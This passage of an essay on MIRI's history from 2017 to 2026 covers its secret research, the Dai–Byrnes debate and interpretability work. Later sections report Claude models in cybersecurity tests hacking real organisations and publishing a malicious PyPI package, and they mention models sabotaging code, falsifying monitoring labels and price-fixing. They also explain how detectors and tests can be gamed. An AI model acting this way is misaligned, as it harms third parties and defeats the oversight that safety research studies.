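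Soares's other reasons were about time. He thought MIRI was in a hurry, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would slow it down without helping the outsiders much. He compared such ideas to the hundreds of pages of notebooks in which the physicist Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism. Most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations. The comparison only works if someone like Maxwell eventually reads the notebooks, and MIRI kept its own private.

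### Which costs materialised

Soares listed five drawbacks of secrecy and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, to help people working elsewhere, to get useful feedback and to raise money. Secrecy would also create social difficulties and extra administrative work.

MIRI's finances didn't suffer in any obvious way:

| Year | Spending | Research staff | Main support |
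|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Just under $2.1 million | At least five hired | Raised $5.85 million, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and $765,000 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum |
| 2018 | Just over $3.75 million | Three hired | Raised $5.1 million, including $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy, $1.02 million from an anonymous Ethereum investor and $529,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund |
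| 2019 | About $6 million | Team grew to 19 | Included a third $1.25 million instalment due from Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Slightly over $7.4 million | Some left at the end of the programme | $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others by December |

These figures cover all of MIRI, including its public research and workshops, and don't show how much went to the private programme. About 42% of the money in 2017 came in cryptocurrency, during a boom. The number of donors fell by 16% in 2018, but MIRI announced the policy only in late November of that year, so secrecy is unlikely to be the main cause.

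At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to add about ten research staff in two years. It added eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020. This took a lot of effort. According to MIRI's review of 2018, it ran eight workshops for computer scientists that year, and one participant had joined full-time. MIRI might have recruited more people, or different people, if candidates had been able to read its research first.

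The harm to other researchers is harder to measure. One commenter on Bensinger's post, who was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI agents do, said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's private insights. Another, Donald Hobson, worried that students who might join MIRI in five years would have less of its work to learn from. Even the older mathematical research became less visible. Scott Garrabrant, who led it, had predicted modest public progress on decision theory and world models in 2018, but rated the published results lower than that. More of MIRI's work had stayed private than he expected.

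Ben Pace supported the policy in the same discussion because he thought original research needs people who can concentrate on their own ideas and ignore fashion. But he also thought secrecy was a very bad way to build a research field. MIRI had accepted this drawback because it believed plenty of other people were already doing outreach.

Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, joined MIRI in 2018 to work on programming languages that would be both fast and reliable. After about 16 months there, he wrote in a comment that some of what he wanted to do didn't work in private, because he needed much more outside feedback. He worked mostly around the edges of the private research and sometimes helped with it directly. He had enjoyed the job and praised the freedom Soares gave him. His comment is one person's recollection, and it doesn't describe the private projects.

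*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* gives a more critical account, but of a later MIRI project. Kwa thought his team had been too cautious about secrecy. When they finally discussed their research with Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on the 2017 programme, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa suggested that a team could work in public until it started getting impressive results, then go private. This would expose weak ideas to criticism and still protect powerful discoveries, though it would not help researchers who feel inhibited from the start. His experience makes it more plausible that secrecy allowed mistakes to last longer in the earlier programme, but there is no public record of a specific mistake that outsiders would have caught.

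### "Largely failed"

In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved in the programme expected the research "to die soon", and that some hoped it would eventually lead to a way to tackle all the basic problems of aligning an AGI for limited tasks. In its review of that year, MIRI called progress steady and significant, but much slower than it wanted, partly because software development is usually slow.

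By December 2019 Soares was disappointed because he had expected more exciting results by then. He had spent the time improving his concepts instead. He felt less confused each week, and sometimes found that one mathematical tool, such as the theory of orderings, applied to several problems that had seemed unrelated. He still predicted significant results before too long. But the main evidence of progress was the researchers' own sense of being less confused, so it was hard to tell whether the work was succeeding slowly or failing.

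In December 2020 MIRI (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares explained that he meant this in a specific sense: neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it the main focus of their work. He gave three possible causes of the failure and could not say which was right:

- MIRI had carried out the research badly.
- The problem was inherently too difficult.
- The underlying theory was wrong.

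The reason MIRI failed matters to anyone who wants to try again. If MIRI carried out the research badly, a better team might succeed with the same ideas. If the problem was too difficult, a new team would probably need far more time or people. If the theory was wrong, a new team should start from different ideas. Outsiders can't narrow down the causes because they have never seen the theory or the code. So although a well-funded team of capable people made too little progress in about four years, that doesn't show that replacing gradient descent is impossible.

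Soares gave a clearer reason for stopping. He thought the work was going too slowly, given how hard the alignment problem seemed and how soon AGI might arrive. As an invented example, suppose a project has a 50% chance of success if it gets another 30 years, but only a 10% chance of getting them before someone builds AGI. Its chance of succeeding in time is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. A new project with a 10% chance of succeeding in time would be better, even if its ideas were less likely to work in the long run. By this reasoning, MIRI could abandon the programme without deciding its theory was wrong. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, and thought someone might rescue the projects by finding out what had gone wrong.

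But MIRI had no better project ready. Its leaders were considering hosting several lines of research, committing to a completely new one, or continuing some of the 2017 ideas in another form. They had not become more optimistic about anyone else's approach, and expected that their next attempt would probably not resemble the research popular elsewhere.

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together. They found that they tested their doubts sooner and changed direction more often. MIRI described the shift away from the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes. Some staff who had worked on the programme left MIRI, some tried to rescue parts of it, and others began new experiments.

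## 2021–2026: Too little time, and a dispute over whether the plan was ever sound

In September 2021, nine months after MIRI announced that its private programme had largely failed, Yudkowsky answered questions from invited researchers in an online chat. One asked how he would redirect everyone working on AI safety if he could. Yudkowsky said he didn't know and couldn't see "a way out through hard work alone".

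Yudkowsky expected that once one group could build AGI, others would follow within three months to two years. The first group would have to use its AGI to stop them, and he thought nobody could align an AGI that powerful in two years. Another participant suggested slowing the research by making the public afraid of it. Yudkowsky asked what the delay would be for "if we all die at the end". He also feared that a frightened public would hand the work to governments, which he trusted less than DeepMind. Within two years, however, he was publicly asking governments for a much longer delay.

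### One chance and a time limit

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why he expected AGI to kill everyone. By then he was asking for much less than proof of safety. He would accept any method of building an AGI that was powerful enough to matter and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky thought safe AGI was possible. He wrote that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He illustrated the difficulty of doing it without the textbook with an example from neural networks. For decades, most networks used an S-shaped curve between their layers, which works badly when there are many layers. A much simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, works far better, but researchers took decades to find and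 adopt it. Yudkowsky expected the first builders of AGI to be stuck with the equivalent of the S-shaped curve.

He gave two reasons why they would not have decades. Computer chips and published algorithms spread, so he guessed that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five other groups would be able to as well. And the first serious mistake with a powerful enough system would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

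In the essay, Yudkowsky also gave up on both kinds of AI that MIRI had hoped for. He now thought human values were far too complicated to teach an AI at the first attempt, which ruled out the coherent extrapolated volition of 2004. The limited, correctable AGI of 2017 looked less hopeless to him but still unworkable, because allowing people to switch it off conflicts with being good at reaching goals. He compared this to training a system that understands arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. It may give that answer on the questions it has practised, but on new ones it will probably use its general skill at arithmetic and answer correctly.

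A reader of the essay disputed that there would be only one chance, since many safety researchers expect AI to improve gradually. Weaker systems would then misbehave first, in ways that people could survive and learn from, and no group would have to stop all the others at once. This is a good answer if the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Yudkowsky thought some would not, because an AI has no reason to turn on its makers until it is strong enough to succeed.

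### Why more researchers would not have been enough

In 2022 Soares illustrated the shortage of time with a hypothetical example in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into 180 pieces of five years each, which different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Within each of these, every step depends on the one before, so extra people can't speed it up.

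If four people start on the long pieces at once and everyone else shares the short ones, the time needed is:

| People on the short pieces | Years to finish the short pieces | Years to finish the long pieces | Years until everything is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 36 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 180 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Going from 18 people to 36 halves the total time, but going from 90 to 180 saves no time. In general, if the longest chain of steps takes *S* years and *N* people share another *P* person-years of work, the project takes at least *S* years or *P*/*N* years, whichever is longer.

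Soares aimed this argument at people who made AI more powerful and defended it by saying their work also helped safety. If AGI is 26 years away and their research brings it two years closer, only 24 years remain, but the long pieces need 25. The project then fails even if the same research completes all 900 person-years of the short pieces.

Nobody has measured how much of alignment research has to happen one step after another. Soares drew on the history of science, doubting that general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry could have come about without one person spending years rethinking the basic concepts. Sometimes a field has to raise a new generation on flawed concepts before anyone can replace them. He also noticed that talented newcomers to alignment each started in a new direction instead of speeding up someone else's work. Yudkowsky's research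 and Christiano's, for example, did not combine.

Readers replied that many directions are useful even if they never combine, because one of them may be quick. If each of 20 directions has an independent 5% chance of succeeding within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. That is a strong case for more researchers, unless every direction needs 25 years, in which case the chance of success within ten years is zero however many people try.

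Soares's figures also assume human researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers the same limit when AIs do AI research. If enough of that research must be done in sequence, running more copies of an AI researcher won't produce an explosion of progress, so the limit could delay superintelligence as well as safety. But AI researchers could also become more intelligent much faster than people can, which might shorten the work that must be done in sequence. Safety would benefit only if people could trust such an AI's safety research.

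### From designing an AI to asking for a halt

In an autumn 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. One person said 52 years, but most said less than ten. If alignment took around 25 years, they would not finish before AGI arrived.

MIRI changed its priorities that year, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in January 2024. Its first priority was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and its second was to build support for a halt by explaining the danger to a wide audience. Research would continue, but MIRI had become more doubtful that alignment work could succeed without a halt to give researchers more time. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them at least to prepare an "off switch", the laws and equipment they would need to impose a halt later.

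MIRI had long considered such an agreement so difficult that even a technical solution looked more likely. Bourgon said it changed its mind because it had lost more of its hope in a technical solution and because the public had turned out to be more receptive than it expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and for a week his article was the magazine's most visited page. Later that year Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader began by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but he knew of no plan with better odds.

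In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That December, MIRI (2025) described its two main teams, communications and governance, in an appeal for donations. The communications team had about seven people. The governance team had drafted a treaty and was studying how inspectors could check what AI chips were being used for. MIRI said it also still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research.

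MIRI's updates in the autumn of 2026 were about policy and communication. They included a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance and a new channel for AI news, AI StopWatch. MIRI still does technical work, but most of its publications are about enforcing a halt rather than designing an AI.

MIRI has plenty of money for this. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the December appeal raised $3.4 million, short of its $6 million goal but more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together with the appeal, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

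### Dai's case that the plan was always bad

In December 2025, Wei Dai argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the original strategy was bad even if alignment was easy, and that people could have known this at the time. His argument counters a possible defence of the strategy, that nobody knew in 2013 how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it was easy. Fox and Sotala had doubted that MIRI would build AGI first, but most of Dai's objections apply even if MIRI had done so.

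Dai's first objection concerns ethics. An AI that acts on humanity's behalf depends on answers to philosophical questions, such as what makes a moral claim true. Yudkowsky had developed his own answers, and Dai thought he was far too confident in them. Dai also thought it was a mistake to solve such problems against a deadline and build the answers into an AI while most professional philosophers still disagreed with them. Another commenter replied that most people believe in God, so anyone who wants the truth has to be willing to reject common beliefs, but acknowledged that other people being wrong doesn't make you right.

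The second objection is that a small team could not find every hidden problem. Even if MIRI had finished a design and found no faults in it, its researchers might still have missed something. Switching the AI on would therefore have been reckless, but if they were cautious enough never to do so, the whole effort would have been pointless.

One participant in the discussion thought a third possibility was that the team has a real solution, checks it repeatedly, and works out a fair way to govern its use. Dai returned to the comparison with cryptography that Karnofsky had borrowed in 2012. Experts worldwide have good reason to look for mistakes in published security proofs, yet some codes turned out years later to be insecure because their proofs relied on false assumptions, for instance about what an attacker could do. Dai would want thousands of first-rate researchers to examine an AI design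 for years or decades, which a small team working quickly and in secret could not arrange. The participant replied that experts do build codes that are probably secure, within known limits, and that other people's overconfidence doesn't show that an expert can never know this.

Both are right about cryptography, but MIRI's private programme lacked two advantages that cryptographers have. Cryptographers' codes have a narrow purpose, and the experts who trust those codes rely on decades of public attempts to break them.

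Dai also objected that success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world, and that most of the world would not have trusted them with it. He compared this with a recent public statement that opposes building superintelligence until it has strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A project that depended on speed and secrecy could hardly have met either condition.

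Finally, Dai blamed the plan for drawing others into the race. Shane Legg first heard about AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Ten years later Legg co-founded DeepMind, after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai also thought that MIRI's hope of building a safe AI had made it harder for advocates of a pause to get attention and money.

### Byrnes replies that every other plan has the same faults

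Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argued the other side because nobody else had. He described his reply as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy.

On the race, Byrnes separated Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI from his efforts to tell people how important and dangerous AI would be. Legg could have heard the talk and met Thiel even if MIRI had never planned to build anything. Byrnes guessed that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to fail and were not trying to beat it. He agreed that the warnings had probably brought AGI closer, but they had also helped create the field of alignment research. Dai himself had urged the institute in 2004 to put more resources into publicising the danger.

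Byrnes accepted the other four faults, but he thought that any project to build superintelligence would share them. He imagined a large international laboratory like the physics laboratory CERN. Its procedures would be fairer than MIRI's, but it would still rely on disputed ethics, miss hidden problems, put a few people within reach of enormous power and expose everyone to a risk that most of them don't want. If it waited for the whole world to agree, someone else would build superintelligence first. Byrnes thought MIRI's argument had always been that its plan was very bad and every other plan was worse. Critics can't answer that argument by listing the plan's faults, because they would have to compare it with a better plan.

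This works only if somebody is bound to build superintelligence. Byrnes believed so, because he thought it would take new ideas rather than enormous computing power, and people were already finding those ideas. Dai's alternative was to pause or slow AI, as he had recommended 12 years earlier. MIRI itself now campaigns for a halt, which makes the idea harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that a halt was achievable in 2013, when far fewer people were worried about AI.

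### Was building an AI ever the plan?

Dai's post originally described MIRI's plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years, and he had always understood the plan to be making technical progress on alignment, creating a public field that could contribute to it, and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He acknowledged that he knew much less about the years of secret research.

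Other people cited earlier statements about building a Friendly AI. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was to work out how to build one and then build it. He summed up the reasoning behind the institute as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or something equivalent to it, creating Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI* had set out the same ambition in 2001.

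Dai removed the phrase about taking over the world, but pointed out that he was describing a debate from before Habryka knew MIRI. After rereading the old discussions, Habryka was more convinced that the debate had happened and that some people had argued for just building the AI.

The documents establish what Yudkowsky intended up to about 2013, but not whether MIRI still meant to build the AGI itself after 2017. Jessica Taylor remembered conversations at MIRI about using an AGI to melt all the world's graphics chips. When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars instead, her colleagues told her it had to be something much bigger. Habryka replied that advising whoever builds an AGI to use it this way is very different from planning to do it yourself.

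Dai thought the later plan for an AGI with a single job had the extra problem that there was no good job for it to do. If it destroyed the world's graphics chips, for example, people would start making new ones the next day.

### Making people smarter first

Dai's pause was meant to give people time to become better at the problem. He had proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, while trying to delay all significant AI projects until those people had grown up and could work on Friendly AI. Human enhancement was an older idea, which the writer Vernor Vinge had listed in 1993 as one possible route to greater-than-human intelligence. Dai also recalled that Justin Shovelain had shown a paper arguing for "intelligence amplification first" to about two dozen people, and that most had more or less agreed.

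In a 2008 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people, and that he might "switch jobs" if someone found a good enough enhancement technique. Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about Friendly AI had nevertheless discouraged others from pursuing enhancement, but had no direct evidence of this.

Byrnes pointed out that most existing geniuses don't work on AI safety, and that geniuses have probably done more to advance dangerous AI than to prevent it. He expected additional geniuses to speed up both safety research and the research that leads to dangerous AI, bringing the same outcome sooner. Parents might one day be able to select for good judgement as well as intelligence, but the science for that doesn't exist yet. Even if it did, he saw no reason parents would choose children who would help with the problem over children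 who would grow up to run AI companies.

Enhancement by embryo selection is also too slow to replace a halt. A child born today would need about 25 years to become a researcher, which is as long as one of the long pieces in Soares's example, so the approach itself needs a halt that lasts for decades.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since accepted much of the rival plan. According to the January 2024 announcement, both now believe that people at their present level of ability should not try to align a superintelligence. They would prefer to enhance human minds first, for example by *uploading* (scanning a brain and running it as a computer program), and then leave the problem to the resulting smarter people. Readers objected that uploading looked many decades away. One also worried that even the kindest person might accidentally destroy humanity after living for millions of years as a superintelligent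 program.

### Credit for stopping, and a criticism that remains

In about 2011, Yudkowsky's colleague Carl Shulman had argued that one of the main purposes of a small Friendly AI team was to have people who could abandon a design they couldn't show to be safe. Habryka thought MIRI had done this when it did the secret research, realised it wasn't going to work, and changed direction. Even Dai praised Yudkowsky for being able to change his mind at all, which Dai thought put him ahead of at least 99% of people, but added that it sometimes took years and that the new position was often wrong too.

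MIRI deserves credit for stopping, but that doesn't fully answer Dai's second objection. MIRI never faced the harder test of having a design that seemed to work, with rivals close behind and no outsiders to check it. Dai thought this was lucky, because if Yudkowsky's ideas had almost worked, MIRI itself might well have destroyed the world.

MIRI's turn to policy also drew praise. One reader admired the humility it must have taken for such a well-known alignment group to put research second. Another expected the change to do harm, because MIRI would gain little political influence but would persuade people to give up technical research. A MIRI staff member also disagreed with the change and wanted MIRI to hire more people to do experiments, arguing that regulators and AI companies would be more likely to listen to technical evidence than to philosophical arguments.

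Other critics have said that MIRI, and Yudkowsky in particular, had too little practical experience with AI systems. One complained in response to the 2025 appeal for donations that Yudkowsky had no training or engineering experience in deep learning and relied on loose analogies. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, answered that experts were divided and that respected ones, such as the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, took Yudkowsky seriously. The critic replied that Hinton shared the worry about extinction but had not vouched for Yudkowsky's technical knowledge.

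Yudkowsky had said in the 2021 chat that he wanted to test a few ideas with machine learning, but that this would take large, secret projects staffed by people he trusted, and he knew of no organisation that could run them. Sabien argued that it never mattered much which kind of AI people built, because any sufficiently powerful one would be hard to make safe. Practical experience would have added little to the mathematics of the shutdown button. But Yudkowsky also predicts that gradient descent will give a powerful AI goals that its makers did not intend, and researchers can now test for at least the early signs of this in trained networks.

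## 2022–2026: How the case against deep learning has fared

MIRI argued against building AGI out of trained networks on three grounds: the networks would be too opaque for anyone to check, they would end up with goals their makers hadn't intended, and people would find it very hard to convey human values to them. MIRI made these claims before any network could hold a proper conversation, so it argued from evolution, mathematics and parables about networks trained to detect tanks. Researchers can now examine powerful networks.

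### Reading a trained network

In 2022 Yudkowsky complained that nobody had any idea what was going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices". Researchers began mapping concepts to combinations of neurons in 2023, but the maps improved understanding less than they had hoped. According to Astral Codex Ten, a combination that supposedly meant "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to God. For practical work such as lie detection, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

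One simple method is the *linear probe*. For example, a researcher might give a three-neuron network many texts about cats and find that the neurons' average activity is (0.8, 0, 0.35). To test a new text, the researcher multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number and adds up the results. Activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70, which suggests cats, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08. The probe takes little compute, but researchers have to decide in advance which concept to look for, and they don't learn what the network does with it.

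Anthropic's tool for translating a model's internal numbers into text doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together. One copy receives the numbers from a single point in the model's processing and writes a description in English. The other has to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The researchers scored the pair by

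1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt numbers) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean).

The trained pairs reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, so the descriptions still lose 20–40% of the variation in the numbers.

To test whether the descriptions reflect what the model is doing, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model already planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers and shifted the model's activity in the direction of the difference between them. This worked about half the time, with the model usually ending its line with "mouse" or "house".

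The tool also helped researchers find a real fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. However, the tool can also produce false details. Given a text about a dynasty, it may name a king whom the text never mentions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked its findings by other methods.

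Nick Cammarata hopes for much more than this. According to thezvi, Cammarata thinks researchers misread many neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", then during training also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. In Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, only 2–4% of the cases remained unexplained. thezvi considers the work important but doesn't see it as a sign that anyone is about to solve interpretability. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on the same finding, quotes an earlier warning from Chris Olah of Anthropic that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

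Two leading interpretability teams have meanwhile stopped making a full explanation of a model's mechanisms their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the team now wanted to work on problems where experiments on today's models could show whether a method worked. Lindsey says Anthropic made a similar change a year later because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it, and because Anthropic increasingly needs to find out why a model misbehaved. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translation into text works well enough for Anthropic to base monitors of its live systems on it. Anthropic's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough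 to be the main defence.

MIRI was right about opacity by its own standard, because nobody can inspect a large network and establish that it has no dangerous goal. Amodei has raised the problem too, pointing out that opacity keeps AI out of some mortgage decisions because the law requires an explanation. But it is no longer accurate to say that researchers have "no idea" what happens inside a model, since they can trace a fault from its internal activity to particular training data.

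Yudkowsky also argued that reading a network's thoughts would not be enough. Suppose 10% of networks have a bad goal, and a detector catches 90% of those with no false alarms. If developers discard every network it flags, the share of bad ones falls from 10% to 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. But if they train a single network until the detector stops flagging it, gradient descent may remove the bad goal or may hide it from the detector. Researchers who use the tool only to find faulty data, as in the Russian case, largely avoid this problem.

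### Whether training instils the wrong goals

Since nobody can read a network's goal, researchers must infer it from the network's behaviour, preferably in situations that its training didn't cover. In 2026, a mistake in setting up some tests created several such situations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open.

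In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to register, and tried to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number it could use to get an address. When that failed, it found a free disposable address that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed, and used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

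Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company also wrote to Congress that the incidents came from the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals, but later backed away from the letter.

By September Anthropic's researchers had tested the explanation. They edited the evidence Mythos 5 could see and restarted it from points partway through the incident. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the events that came before them. These copies were much more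 likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An unreleased research model realised that its surroundings were real and stopped at once, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran the episode.

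Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some evidence that tests are still useful. It reports that models with a strong tendency to think about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and that models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

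These incidents support only part of MIRI's claim about goals. MIRI had feared that a planner arising inside a network would have a more or less random goal. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise, and no attempt at concealment. The models pursued the task as their makers intended, but put too much weight on finishing it relative to avoiding harm. Other cases are harder to explain as excessive diligence. In July 2026 Anthropic published studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, among other things.

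None of this tests Yudkowsky's fear that the worst goals will show only once an AI can defeat its makers.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers better news for people who want to correct trained networks. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten measurable failures, such as deception, flattery and power seeking, in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents worked on each failure at once. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked the score before trying again, for up to two days.

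For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed 0.3/0.6 = 50% of the gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests of the same failure. The geometric mean of two results is the square root of their product, so 80% on one test and 0% on the other gives 0%, while an ordinary average would give 40%. The experimenters also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

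The agents' top method beat the untrained model on a hidden test for all ten failures, and the methods the agents selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures, the agents' best method beat theirs every time. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it owed something to luck.

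The study supports Christiano's view that trainers can deliberately select against bad behaviour, as evolution never did. But one of its side experiments supports MIRI. When the agents trained against a single test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to the hidden test. A network can learn to pass a test without learning the behaviour the test is meant to measure, and researchers can guard against this only where they have several good tests.

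Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because fixes can be tested with a benchmark rather than by fallible human judgement. Much of alignment research has no such benchmark. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents take over that research too, they could produce a convincing but wrong case that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if they aren't trying to sabotage the work.

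### What MIRI had claimed about human values

Yudkowsky used a story about a genie to illustrate how hard it is to state what people want. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out. The wish left out that she should survive and not be badly burned. Yudkowsky argued that a safe wish would have to include every judgement the person would make about the outcome.

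In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, published in October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's leaders should consider alignment easier than they had thought. He pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett agreed with the standard reply that an AI may understand human values without caring about them. But his argument concerned the separate task of producing a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones, which MIRI called *value identification*. Knowledge hidden inside an AI isn't enough for this, because the AI might lie or stay silent, but people can ask GPT-4 to judge an outcome and use its answer. Barnett thought that such models would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as an average person.

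In Barnett's paraphrase, MIRI's people answered that the hard part had always been to point an AI in any chosen direction, and that choosing the right direction was perhaps 1% of the problem. The older statements he collected support both sides:

| Year | Statement | What it treats as difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yudkowsky praises a commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence | Understanding language |
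| 2016 | Soares writes that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task" | Identifying values |
| 2017 | MIRI's technical agenda calls it implausible to write out people's intentions in full, and adds that an AI that works them out must also be built to pursue them | Identifying values and pursuing them |
| 2017 | Soares says in a talk that the critical work is mostly in learning the objective and connecting it properly to the part that acts | Identifying values and pursuing them |

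So MIRI had long distinguished between an AI knowing human values and caring about them. But as Barnett said, it had also expected identifying those values to be hard in itself. It had proposed solving this by having an AI learn values from examples, which is roughly what language models turned out to do. Rob Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become this good at language so early. Barnett guessed that they had expected this only just before AGI, too late to be useful.

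The remaining dispute is whether an average person's judgement is good enough. Critics doubted it because, much as Yudkowsky had argued to Christiano, a hard enough search will find the judge's mistakes. A judge that is reliable in conversation may therefore be a very bad target for an optimiser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge gives good plans at most 90 points but mistakenly gives 100 to one disastrous plan in a million. Someone who submits ten plans has a 0.001% chance of including one of these disastrous plans. An AI that considers a billion plans will find about a thousand of them, and will choose one because it scores 100.

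Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, and noted that Yudkowsky had said he was asking only for an AI that doesn't kill everyone. He read coherent extrapolated volition as an ideal, not a minimum for survival. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's standard, but it doesn't solve the problem of the thousand mistakes. An AI that considered only a few ordinary plans would mostly avoid those mistakes, but it might not be capable enough for the jobs MIRI had in mind.

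There is already some evidence that a model can understand a value without acting on it. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, playing a business in a test, found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical.

### The choice of 2000 to 2017

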